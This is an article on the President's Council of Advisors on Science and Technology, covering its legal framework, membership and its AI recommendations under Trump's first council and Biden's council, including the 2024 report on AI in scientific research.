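# The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and its advice on AI, 2019–2026

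## What the council is and how it gives advice

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of experts, most of them from outside the US government, that advises the president on science, technology and innovation policy. The outside members come mainly from universities and companies and serve part-time without pay. According to PCAST's *Letter to the President on Future Opportunities for Science and Technology* (2025), no other body of outsiders has the job of advising the president and the White House on these subjects. The council gives its advice in reports and letters, and it cannot make rules, award grants or give orders to agencies.

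Each president re-establishes the council by executive order, a written directive to the executive branch that a later president can revoke. Each administration appoints new members, and the council's approach to artificial intelligence (AI) has changed with them. Three councils have served since 2019, one in each of Donald Trump's terms and one under Joe Biden, and all three have addressed AI.

### Earlier councils

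FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, notes in *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) that presidents have assembled panels of this kind since 1933, though with some long breaks. Franklin Roosevelt created the Science Advisory Board that year, and it lasted until 1935. Harry Truman set up a new committee in 1951. Dwight Eisenhower brought it into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee.

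Richard Nixon abolished that committee in 1973, after some members publicly opposed projects he backed, including a supersonic airliner. Ronald Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, later formed a smaller White House Science Council, but it reported to Keyworth, not the president. George H. W. Bush restored direct reporting to the president in 1990 with the first panel called PCAST, and Bill Clinton kept a version of it.

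Every president since then has issued his own order: George W. Bush in September 2001, Barack Obama in April 2010, Trump in October 2019, Biden in January 2021 and Trump again in January 2025. The latest is Executive Order 14177, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). It revoked Biden's order and gave the new council two years, until January 2027. Trump has since extended that term to 30 September 2027 through a general order, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

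PCAST had a fairly steady mix of members before 2017. Under Clinton, Bush and Obama, it included university researchers and people from major companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The company members were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, and seldom chief executives. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* reports that every PCAST since 2001, except the two Trump appointed, has had at least ten academic researchers.

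### From appointment to report

The president chooses the members without a Senate vote, and Order 14177 allows up to 24. Two must be White House officials: the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto. They co-chair the council and may pick up to two vice chairs from the outside members. The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019) for Trump's first council said members served "at the pleasure of the President", so he could dismiss them at will.

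The council's topics come largely from the White House, because Order 14177 requires it to answer requests from the president or the co-chairs, who are administration officials. Members must also gather ideas from researchers, companies, universities, national laboratories, foundations and state, local and tribal governments. Congress sets some of the agenda too. Two laws, one on high-performance computing and one on nanotechnology, call for an outside advisory panel, and presidents have given both jobs to PCAST. The council therefore periodically reviews the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research, including AI.

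A small team of members, usually called a working group, then studies the topic, consults specialists, collects evidence and produces a draft. Scientific American reports that subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, but that the reports are largely prepared by staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington. A member's name on a report is therefore stronger evidence that they approved it than that they wrote it.

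The draft then goes to the full council, which discusses it at a public meeting and votes on whether to approve it. Neither Order 14177 nor the law on advisory committees requires this vote, which is a matter of practice. The law does require minutes that record the members' conclusions and include a copy of every report they approved.

Finally, the report goes to the president. Under the Department of Energy charter of 2019, the council could report directly, when it met the president, or through the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under the U.S. Code, only the president or a federal officer may decide what action to take on an advisory committee's recommendations, unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise. The president can adopt all of a report, part of it or none of it.

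When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress within one year either what he proposes to do about the recommendations or why he will not act on them. Executive Order 14177 assigns all the president's duties under the advisory committee law, except this one, to the Secretary of Energy.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

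The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs PCAST. In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) counted over a thousand committees under the Act, with more than 75,000 outside experts serving on them. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), the Act generally applies to any group that advises the executive branch and has at least one member who is not a federal employee. Before such a committee can meet, it must have a charter on file that states its purpose, cost and expected number of meetings.

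The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires every advisory committee meeting to be open to the public, with timely notice in the Federal Register. Anyone interested may attend, speak or file a statement, subject to reasonable rules. A designated federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it. The public may inspect the committee's papers, including drafts, unless they are exempt under the freedom of information law.

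The president can waive notice of a meeting for national security reasons. The president or the head of the host agency can also close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, such as the discussion of classified material, but must give the reasons in writing. A committee that has held a closed session must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

The government announces ordinary PCAST meetings in the Federal Register. For example, it published *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) on 7 October 2024, 25 days before a meeting on 1 November. The notice listed the hours, the address at the National Academy of Sciences, a contact for people who wanted to attend, and plans for a livestream. Few people seem to read such notices in advance. One from September 2021 had 17 views during its preview period, according to the Federal Register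 (2021) website.

The requirement of balance is much softer. For committees that Congress creates, the Act requires membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and safeguards against undue influence by the appointing authority or any special interest, according to the National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005). A president who creates a committee must follow the same guidelines, but only "to the extent they are applicable". The regulations that implement the Act add little here. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees across the government, rewrote them in December 2025 as part of a wider rule, *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) in the Federal Register. The current text, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025),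 gives its detailed advice on achieving balance in a section on "discretionary" committees, which an agency head is free to create or close. PCAST falls in the other category because it exists by presidential directive.

Order 14177 sets its own standard, that the outside members have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", but it creates no right that a person could enforce in court. A president therefore has wide freedom to fill the council with people who share his priorities, and FABBS observes that the council tends to represent the interests of the administration. Feinstein and Hemel wrote in 2020 that little was known about whether advisory committees in general meet the standard of balance.

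Working groups mostly fall outside the Act because, under the eCFR rules, its requirements generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee and not directly to a federal officer or agency. Order 14177 closely fits this exemption, since it allows PCAST's subgroups to supply "preliminary information directly to the PCAST". A working group can therefore meet in private, without public notice or minutes, and choose which experts to hear. The public becomes involved when the draft reaches the full council, after most of the choices about evidence and emphasis have been made. Reporting to the council is also close to reporting to an official, because White House officials chair the council.

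PCAST's 2019 charter went beyond this minimum. It required the designated federal officer to approve and attend subcommittee meetings as well as full council meetings, and it opened subcommittee records to inspection under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Pay, conflicts of interest and the Energy Department

Outside members receive travel expenses and a daily allowance, but no salary. The 2019 charter classed them as "special government employees", a legal category for people who work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days a year. Advisers can instead be appointed as representatives, who speak for an interest group and face looser ethics rules. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, criticised agencies for appointing experts as representatives of their own fields, because special government employees are reviewed for conflicts of interest. Order 14177 does not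 specify which status the current members hold, but by GAO's reasoning, people the president picks for their expertise should be special government employees.

That status makes members subject to section 208 of the federal criminal code, which forbids them to take a substantial part in any "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. A particular matter focuses on specific parties or an identifiable class, such as the makers of AI chips. Broad policy for a large and varied population does not count. For example, a chip executive on the council could vote to recommend more federal money for science in general, but would have a conflict of interest over a recommendation on export licences for chips.

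Ethics regulations relax the conflict-of-interest rule for advisory committees. A member whose conflict comes only from an outside job may take part in a matter that affects a whole class of companies, as long as it has no special effect on the member's employer. This exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so a founder or chief executive with a large holding may still need a waiver. To grant one, the official responsible for the appointment reviews the member's financial disclosure and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The waiver lets the member take part while keeping the financial interest, and the public can request a copy of it.

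The Department of Energy hosts and funds PCAST, files its charter and publishes its meeting notices. PCAST is one of more than 20 committees the department supports, according to its *Federal Advisory Committee Management*. In 2019 the department put the cost at $1 million a year, including the equivalent of two full-time staff. Order 14177 gives the department no say over what the council recommends, and the White House runs the council day to day. One renewal notice in the Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, has the Energy Department's heading but lists an OSTP email address for questions.

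### PCAST, OSTP and the National Science and Technology Council

Two other White House bodies are easy to confuse with PCAST. One is the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), an office of government staff that Congress created in 1976. OSTP advises the president day to day, helps coordinate science policy across agencies, and administers PCAST. Congress gave it about $5.5 million a year between 2014 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

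President Clinton established the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) in 1993. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president, cabinet secretaries and heads of science agencies. Committees of officials do most of its work, such as writing joint research plans for federal agencies. Because everyone on it works for the government, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, and the NSTC does not have to meet in public. The NSTC can ask PCAST for outside advice, and Executive Order 14177 requires PCAST to provide it.

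The same person often runs OSTP, the NSTC and PCAST. In Trump's first term, Kelvin Droegemeier directed OSTP, managed the NSTC and led PCAST, and Obama's OSTP director, John Holdren, also co-chaired PCAST. This overlap helps explain why *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House published in October 2016, is often mistaken for a PCAST report. Obama had an active PCAST at the time, but the NSTC's Committee on Technology produced the report. Federal officials wrote it, and many of its recommendations concerned what their own agencies should do.

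## The first Trump administration's council, 2019–2021: funding and institutes for AI

Obama's council last met in January 2017, and Trump went more than 33 months without one before establishing his own through Executive Order 13895 on 22 October 2019. The order allowed up to 16 outside members, set a term of two years and made the director of OSTP the chair. Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, was the director at the time.

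Trump's order treated AI mainly as a matter of economic competition. It grouped AI with quantum information science, which uses quantum effects to compute, communicate and measure. According to the order, the country's handling of such technologies would determine whether they "give rise to new American industries or challenge American values". The stated aim was "American technological dominance", to be achieved through closer ties between government, companies and universities.

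The next day John Holdren, who had co-chaired Obama's council, gave the revival a qualified welcome in *Former Science Advisor John Holdren Comments on Trump's Executive Order*. He praised Droegemeier but objected to the late start, Trump's apparent lack of interest in what scientists thought, and the absence of climate change from the agenda. He was comparing the new council with Obama's, which completed nearly 40 studies in eight years. The late start mattered because the new council first met only 14 months before Trump's term ended.

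### Members

Six of the first seven members worked for companies (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019, *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). Dario Gil directed IBM Research, Shane Wall was chief technology officer of HP, and Catherine Bessant ran operations and technology at Bank of America. A.N. Sreeram managed research at the chemical company Dow, H. Fisk Johnson was chief executive of the household products maker S. C. Johnson, and Sharon Hrynkow was chief scientific officer of the biotech company Cyclo Therapeutics. The only academic was Birgitta Whaley, a Berkeley chemistry professor who studied quantum information.

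Everyone who joined later was an academic. In November 2019 the White House named two engineering professors, Shannon Blunt of the University of Kansas and Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska of Ohio State University. In a statement quoted in E&E News' *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel*, Droegemeier presented them as the academic voices he had promised. MIT News reported that in April 2020 the White House chose Daniela Rus, director of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also chose the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb, whom Droegemeier had asked to serve, according to *AAS Member Avi Loeb to Join White House Science Advisory Panel* (Fienberg 2020). Theresa Mayer and the cancer researcher Hussein Tawbi completed the group.

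In all, 13 outside members served, six from companies and seven from academia. The council never filled its 16 seats. Droegemeier said in June 2020 that he expected three more members soon, but the December list has no new names.

Several members knew AI well. Gil had led IBM's AI and quantum computing groups and testified to the Senate about the company's work on machine learning. Wall also directed HP Labs, whose research included AI. Bessant had helped set up a group at Harvard in 2018 on the responsible use of AI, which looked at algorithmic bias, job losses and data privacy.

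Gil was the member most directly involved in the advice on AI, as chair of the subcommittee that drafted it. Rus was the council's most senior academic in the field but probably contributed little to the draft. Droegemeier swore Rus in on 30 June 2020, a few hours before the council adopted the recommendations, according to PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020). Gil left soon afterwards for the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science.

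### A brief to speed up existing policy

White House officials gave the council a narrow task at its first meeting, on 18 November 2019. According to *PCAST Seeks Quick Ways to Drive 'Industries of the Future'* (Thomas, 2019), Droegemeier asked for "actionable" recommendations for the time being, rather than the detailed reports earlier councils had written. OSTP had coined the label "Industries of the Future" that year for AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing and 5G telecommunications. Droegemeier added synthetic biology, which the council later widened to biotechnology.

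Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff, wanted a five-year plan and a one-year plan for these industries. He told the members, "Don't reinvent the wheel for the five year vision." They were to combine existing policies into one strategy and find ways to accelerate them. Much of what they later recommended therefore resembled what the administration was already doing, so the council's own influence is hard to isolate.

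Droegemeier also said that a "lumbering, slow, cumbersome, bureaucratic framework" held back American research more than a shortage of money did, while other countries moved faster. He suggested that the council design an alternative in which companies, universities, charities and government laboratories worked together, and called it "an experiment at scale".

### The June 2020 recommendations

The council met by video on 30 June 2020 and adopted a set of recommendations, which it published as *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future*. *PCAST Issues Recommendations to Grow Research and Workforce Opportunities* (2020), a summary by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates, puts the number at 21. Gil argued that computing power and data had turned AI, an old field, into one of the most important technologies of the era, and that the United States could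 not assume it would stay ahead. He said the country needed more public investment, different partnerships between sectors and many more skilled workers.

Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, gave the meeting a recent example from the pandemic. He said a public dataset of more than 167,000 articles on COVID-19 had led to over 1,500 AI tools and techniques. The number of tools shows how quickly researchers took up the data, but not how much the tools helped doctors or patients.

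The council's main funding recommendation was to increase federal spending on non-defence AI research tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year. Kratsios reminded the same meeting that Trump had already promised to double spending on AI and quantum research within two years, which requires faster growth of about 41% a year.

The council also recommended that NSF set up at least one AI institute in every state, at an estimated cost of $1 billion over five years, or roughly $20 million per state. NSF was already planning six such institutes (Schwarber 2020, *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'*). The council wanted to link this larger group of institutes into "National AI Consortia" that would share data, computing power and good practice.

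For comparison, the council thought it reasonable to expect American companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on AI research within five years, an amount public funding would not match. The problems it listed for researchers included AI that learns from less data, AI that can infer causes, trustworthy AI, and new hardware to succeed graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run.

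Other proposals aimed to connect sectors. Companies would pledge equipment for national AI testbeds, and AI specialists would spend time in residence at partner organisations. Agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Institutes of Health would prepare large datasets for AI research. The council also proposed an "Accelerated Discovery Workflow", in which AI would search the literature, classical or quantum computers would run simulations, and generative models would then suggest new candidates, such as materials, to test.

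Gil's employer, IBM, did research in both AI and quantum computing, the report's two main fields. The report also recommended spending $500 million over five years on public quantum computing facilities, partly to help create a market for American hardware and software. A company such as IBM could expect to gain from that. This does not make the advice wrong, and universities similarly stood to gain from the AI institutes.

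On training, the council proposed AI curricula from primary school to postgraduate level, and incentives to recruit and keep AI teachers at universities. NSF would offer a graduate fellowship to every computer science student whose grades passed a set threshold. It would also fund up to 50 "STEM Retraining Boards", at up to $1 million each, to direct workers from other fields towards technical jobs.

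Gil stressed the need to attract the best people from around the world, but Schwarber found no specific measures in the report to make the United States more attractive to foreign students and scholars. At the council's first meeting, the chair of the National Science Board had described a steep fall in student visas, and some members had suggested that the council take up visa policy. Droegemeier turned the discussion to research security and researchers' duty to disclose their foreign ties.

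### Risk and trustworthiness

The council approached the risks of AI mainly through technical standards. It proposed an "AI maturity model", which NIST could lead with other agencies and industry. The model would include standards for trustworthy AI, covering fairness, explainability, security, reproducibility and transparency. It would also include a framework for assessing the technology and for "precision regulations". The council also called for basic research on AI security, privacy and ethics.

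PCAST's June minutes record no discussion of the deliberate misuse of AI or of people losing control of it. Gil's subcommittee did recommend a continuous review of the security implications of quantum technology. Its members appear to have thought trustworthiness would help AI spread, and the minutes mention no conditions developers would have to meet before releasing a system.

### Institutes of the Future

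The council's most ambitious proposal was a new kind of laboratory, the Industries of the Future Institute. The idea came from the council's chair, Droegemeier, who had suggested a similar one in 2019 under the name "Alpha Institutes". In the June report, the council envisioned each institute having several hundred to a few thousand researchers from government, companies and universities. The first two would apply AI to biotechnology and advanced manufacturing.

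The council modelled its proposed institutes on Bell Laboratories, the telephone monopoly's research arm. It argued that no single organisation could now bear the cost and risk of taking research from basic science to a finished product, and that several sectors would have to share them.

A second report, *Industries of the Future Institutes*, filled in the design. The council approved it unanimously on 18 December 2020, according to PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020), and it came out in January 2021. The slides for that meeting, PCAST's *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), explain how an institute would work:

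- **Management:** A board of directors and a full-time executive director would run each institute with a small staff. The participating sectors would have balanced, ideally equal, shares in oversight, and a national office would connect the institutes.
- **Legal form:** Each would probably be a limited liability company, which could earn licensing income and return benefits to its partners. It could set up a separate charity alongside.
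- **Money:** Several federal agencies would provide the initial funding. Over time most of the money would come from the other participants.
- **Intellectual property:** Partners would sign one simple master agreement. A neutral third party could hold sensitive datasets, so that companies could contribute data without revealing secrets to competitors.
- **Administration:** Researchers could change direction easily and move between the institute and their home employer. Evaluation would rest on a ten-year strategic plan and a regular business plan, with as little reporting as possible.

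One of the institutes' goals was to contribute to frameworks for the "responsible, ethical, and equitable" design and use of new technologies. The slides do not explain how.

A new legal form probably would not have removed the bureaucracy that Droegemeier complained of. Chris Fall, who led the Energy Department's Office of Science, had told the council in 2019 that contractors ran nearly all the department's laboratories and already had wide authority to form partnerships. Fall said the obstacle was that the contracting staff and lawyers had no time to work out new arrangements on top of their ordinary backlog. Federal seed money for the new institutes would have had to pass through similar offices. The slides include no budget for the plan, which relied on companies to pay for much of the work in the long run. Yet the council itself classed basic research as high-risk because nobody can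 know its practical uses in advance.

### What came of the advice

Droegemeier promised in June 2020 that the first report would not "sit on a shelf", and parts of it matched later policy. On funding, however, the White House and Congress acted before the council. The president had already promised to double AI research spending, and the Senate Commerce Committee held its *Industries of the Future* (2020) hearing on 15 January, more than five months before the council adopted its recommendations.

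Congress then passed the Industries of the Future Act as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021. Kratsios told the council in December 2020 that the bill included a plan to raise yearly federal research spending on all these industries to $10 billion by 2025, and to double AI and quantum research by 2022. He thanked the members for contributing to the agenda, but the record does not show that they originated either target. Congress would also still have to appropriate the money. The Act did lead to two reports: OSTP's *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021), which went to Congress in May 2021, under Biden, and a full report on federal investments (OSTP 2022).

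NSF had also planned its first six AI institutes before the council reported, so the council did not originate the programme. It contributed the goal of having an institute in every state. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, spoke in similar terms in December 2020, listing "AI in all U.S. states" among the agency's areas of work, though there were only seven institutes by then.

The council contributed most to the multi-sector institutes, which had the least time to develop. When the members voted in December 2020, they still planned to hold listening sessions and possibly issue a public request for information, and they had not begun choosing sites or partners. Trump left office a month later, and within six weeks of the vote Biden had revoked the order that created the council, according to the Federal Register.

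## The Biden administration's council, 2021–2025: generative AI and AI in research

According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, or CAIDP (2023), Biden signed Executive Order 14007, which set up his council, on 27 January 2021. This was one week into his term, whereas Trump had taken 33 months to set up his first council. Biden's order gave the council a broad list of policy areas, from the economy and energy to public health and racial equity, while Trump's had centred on AI and quantum research.

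### Chairs and members

The council began with three co-chairs. Eric Lander, a geneticist who had co-chaired Obama's PCAST, was Biden's science adviser and director of OSTP. Frances Arnold, a biochemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Maria Zuber was a geophysicist and vice president for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lander resigned in February 2022 after a White House review found evidence that he had mistreated staff. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, was acting co-chair until October 2022, when Arati Prabhakar took over as OSTP director and co-chair.

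The White House announced the full membership on 22 September 2021 in *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors on Science* (2021). Of the 30 people listed, including the co-chairs, 18 held university posts and seven worked for companies. The other five were Lander, three people who had retired or left senior posts, and a climate specialist at a think tank. In *Biden announces new cadre of outside science advisers*, Brugger (2021) described the change as scientists replacing some of the Trump-era industry executives. Company members made up about a quarter of the new council, down from nearly half of Trump's.

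Six members were especially close to the council's work on AI:

- **Terence Tao**, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and winner of the Fields Medal.
- **Laura Greene**, a physicist at Florida State University who studies superconductors.
- **Eric Horvitz**, an AI researcher and chief scientific officer of Microsoft.
- **Bill Dally**, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, who invented hardware designs on which modern AI runs.
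- **Lisa Su**, chief executive of the rival chipmaker AMD, whom Trump later appointed to his second council.
- **William Press**, a computer scientist and computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who had been a vice-chair of Obama's council.

The council's reports on semiconductors (2022) and cyber-physical resilience (2024) touched on AI, but its main work on the subject came from a working group led by Greene and Tao, neither of whom was an AI specialist.

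### The working group on generative AI

The council launched the group in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the White House's *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023), the group was to assess the opportunities and risks of generative AI and advise on how to develop and deploy it as equitably, responsibly and safely as possible. Besides Greene and Tao, the members were Dally, Horvitz, Press, Su, the economist Jon Levin, the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter and Phil Venables, who ran information security at Google Cloud. Four of the nine worked for companies that sold AI or the chips and cloud computing behind it.

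The group invited written ideas of up to five pages by 1 August 2023 and asked the public five questions:

1. How can people get reliable information, and know that a piece of media really comes from its claimed source?
2. How should society deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
3. What technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
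4. How can the public's contact with elected representatives avoid being drowned out by AI-generated noise?
5. How can everyone, including political and scientific leaders, learn to recognise AI-generated misinformation and impersonation?

All five concerned false content or its effects on democracy. A forum post also titled *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* quotes a notice that called disinformation and deepfakes the group's "initial focus" and said that requests on other aspects of generative AI might follow. The notice also said that any remedy should preserve freedom of speech.

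The replies showed how difficult that would be. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2023) answered every question and warned of "very serious threats to democratic integrity". The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2023), was more concerned about a possible remedy. It supported tools that let newspapers and human rights monitors show where an image came from, but opposed any law requiring them. It argued that such a law would suppress lawful images from people who could not afford the tools, did not know about them, or would be in danger if someone traced a picture back to them. It asked the group to recommend more transparency and accountability instead.

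The council held two expert sessions in San Diego on 19 May 2023, one on AI in science and one on AI's impact on society. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) lists six speakers: Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Daron Acemoglu, and Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy.

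Anandkumar described a language model that her team had trained on viral and bacterial genomes. After further training on coronavirus variants from the pandemic's first year, it generated variants that appeared later, including delta and omicron. She also reported that AI had produced weather forecasts about 45,000 times faster than conventional models could. Li argued that AI should make workers more productive rather than replace them, according to *PCAST Discusses AI Implications*, a newsletter article from the social science association COSSA. The working group later argued the same about AI and scientists.

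### How the subject narrowed to science

Council members briefed Biden on AI in September 2023 (McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). On 30 October, Biden signed the wide-ranging Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In it, he asked PCAST how AI could help researchers work on large social and global problems, and which practices would make its use effective and responsible.

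That became the subject of the group's only major report, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024). According to its introduction, other reports and actions under the order would cover the authenticity of images and video, along with national security, jobs, education and criminal justice. The group also dropped "generative" from its name and gained a tenth member, John Banovetz, 3M's chief technology officer.

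The group had done some work on its original questions. The experts it consulted included Hany Farid, who studies the detection of faked images, Andy Parsons of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, the BBC's head of research and development, and a White House adviser on democracy. The president's request did not rule out a second report based on those conversations, but the council appears never to have published one. The closest it came was in its advice for scientists, where it recommended research on tools to tell synthetic data from real data and said it expected AI to help journals detect manipulated images and plagiarism. The council published no answer to the people and organisations that had written in about elections and deepfakes.

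### The five findings and recommendations

The council voted unanimously on 23 April 2024 to send the report to Biden, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The White House published *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024) six days later. The report pairs each of its five findings with a recommendation.

**Access to models and computing.** The council found that lack of access to advanced AI models was holding back important research. Companies owned most of the largest models, so outside scientists struggled to check or adapt work that relied on them. The council feared a "digital divide" between rich and poor institutions, and an "AI monoculture" in which research depended on a few suppliers and designs.

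The council's remedy was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal service offering computing power, data, models and user support. A two-year pilot had begun in January 2024, and the council wanted the government to expand it quickly to full scale. An earlier federal task force had estimated the cost at about $500 million a year for six years, or $3 billion.

Dally told the April meeting that the United States risked losing its lead by investing too little, and pointed to India's plan to spend $1.2 billion on national AI infrastructure. Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google could all hope to supply a larger NAIRR. But the recommendation was also meant to make researchers less dependent on a few technology companies, which was not obviously in those companies' interest.

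AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins were trained on public databases that scientists had built over decades. The council found that the government held many other valuable datasets that researchers could not easily use, such as military satellite images that could help predict the spread of wildfires. It recommended expanding secure access for approved researchers and releasing carefully anonymised versions of the data.

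Several techniques could protect privacy. Differential privacy adds controlled random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, and federated learning trains a model without gathering all the data in one place. The council warned that none of these gives complete protection. It also wanted agencies to enforce their rules on sharing data from publicly funded research, and to extend those rules to AI models trained on that data.

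**Collaboration.** The third finding was that AI offers unusual opportunities for universities, companies and government laboratories to work together. The council recommended funding both basic and applied research of this kind, even if agencies had to change how they dealt with industry. Trump's first council had proposed a new type of institute for this purpose, whereas Biden's worked through existing programmes and paid more attention to the risks. It advised partners to settle intellectual property rights at the outset and ensure that a company's commercial incentives matched the project's public goals.

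**Responsible use.** The fourth finding was that AI used without proper benchmarks and checks can produce unreliable results, which can damage a whole field because scientists build on each other's work. The council recommended that funding agencies consider requiring a "responsible AI use plan" from applicants. Applicants would assess risks such as bias, privacy leaks and harmful applications, and explain how people would supervise any automated process. Agencies would supply example procedures to limit the paperwork. The council also asked NSF and NIST to keep funding research on how to measure accuracy, fairness and reproducibility.

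The council found that the best results require both AI and human expertise. It urged agencies to fund experiments with new ways of working, without making them compulsory. It also suggested that universities and publishers give more credit for work that traditional measures overlook, such as curating a good dataset.

### Two examples: superconductors and weather

The report illustrates its case with seven areas of science. One is the search for new materials, especially superconductors, which carry electricity with little or no loss. The known practical ones need extreme cooling, break easily and cost a lot. Nobody had designed a superconductor from theory, so nearly every discovery had come from trial and error.

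The council saw three ways for AI to help. A model could first look for patterns in data on what existing materials contain, how they are made and how they behave. It could then predict a property of an untested material, such as the temperature at which it becomes superconducting, so that laboratories could skip poor candidates. It could also use information about manufacturing to rule out materials that no factory could make. As evidence of progress, the report cited company researchers who had used AI to design millions of new materials, nearly half a million of them probably stable enough to make.

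Greene was sceptical about that evidence. Minutes of the approval meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), record her saying that nobody in her field, correlated electron materials, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Tao added that laboratory experiments were the final arbiter. A stable material is not necessarily useful, and the report left the search for candidates with specific properties to future systems. Greene co-led the group that wrote the report, but it did not mention her doubt.

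The weather and climate example had firmer support. Conventional models divide the Earth into a grid and simulate every point step by step. The main US global forecasting model used a grid of about 13 kilometres. One advanced climate model using a 3-kilometre grid would need weeks on a supercomputer to produce a single possible outcome for the next ten years.

AI can add the missing detail through "downscaling", in which a model trained on local weather and geography converts a coarse simulation into one with a resolution of 1 kilometre or less. Researchers can't estimate how likely a rare event is, such as a severe storm surge in a particular town, from a single run. Downscaling is thousands of times faster than a traditional simulation, so they can generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and make that estimate.

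The council said clearly that AI weather forecasts still depended on conventional models for their starting data and for checking. It was less careful in predicting that being caught unprepared by extreme weather would "become a thing of the past", because even an excellent forecast helps only if people receive it and can act on it.

### Errors, bias and human oversight

PCAST explained that a generative model produces likely sequences of words or structures rather than simply storing facts, so it can produce convincing but false statements. The council thought science was better placed than most fields to deal with this, because scientists already test claims through experiments, clinical trials and simulations. It also wanted models' answers to come with well-calibrated confidence levels, so that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, would be right about 70% of the time.

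On bias, the report warned that a system trained mainly on one population may work less well for another. It gave image recognition as an example, but also cited research on how changes to the algorithms that select tax audits could reduce the disproportionate auditing of Black taxpayers. Press was less worried at the April meeting. He had asked a language model to write code for analysing census data, and when he then asked how to check the results for bias, it wrote another program to do so. Press concluded that such tools were ethically neutral and could check themselves without a human's pride of ownership. His example shows that a model can help an expert who thinks to ask about bias, but it is little evidence about users who never ask, which was the problem the responsible-use plans were meant to address.

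To make results reproducible, the council wanted scientists to state exactly which version of a model they used and to share models and data where safe. It also wanted permanent labels on synthetic data, so that later researchers would not mistake it for observations.

To address deliberate misuse, the council called for screening and monitoring to stop people from using AI protein design to create biological threats, and for closer supervision of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But the report did not examine how people might lose control of advanced AI, and the council judged that the "greater risk" was failing to lead the world in understanding and using the technology.

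The council's main safeguard was human supervision. It considered generative AI far too unreliable to run continuously without people, and thought experts would still need to oversee automated laboratories for decades. It expected scientists using AI to outperform both scientists working without it and fully automated research in the near and medium term.

### What came of the advice

The White House publicly launched the report on 6 May 2024. According to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024), the same event marked the start of the NAIRR pilot and its first release of computing resources to researchers. The pilot was under way before the council reported, so it did not result from the advice. The council had asked for the full-scale version, which depended on Congress, and Congress had provided no dedicated money by April 2024. Tao described the pilot as a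 small programme running on donated resources.

In its final letter to Biden, in January 2025, the council listed AI among the critical issues it had worked on. It also cited prototyping hubs that had followed from its earlier advice on semiconductors and biomanufacturing.

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the web page *PCAST: Working Group on Generative AI* records. The council had already delivered its report, but the revoked order had also backed the NAIRR and assigned the questions about authentic content to other parts of government. The responsible-use plans also lost political support, because the council had wanted agencies to base them partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden White House document. Trump replaced the council on 23 January.

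### AI as an assistant, and the mathematics of 2026

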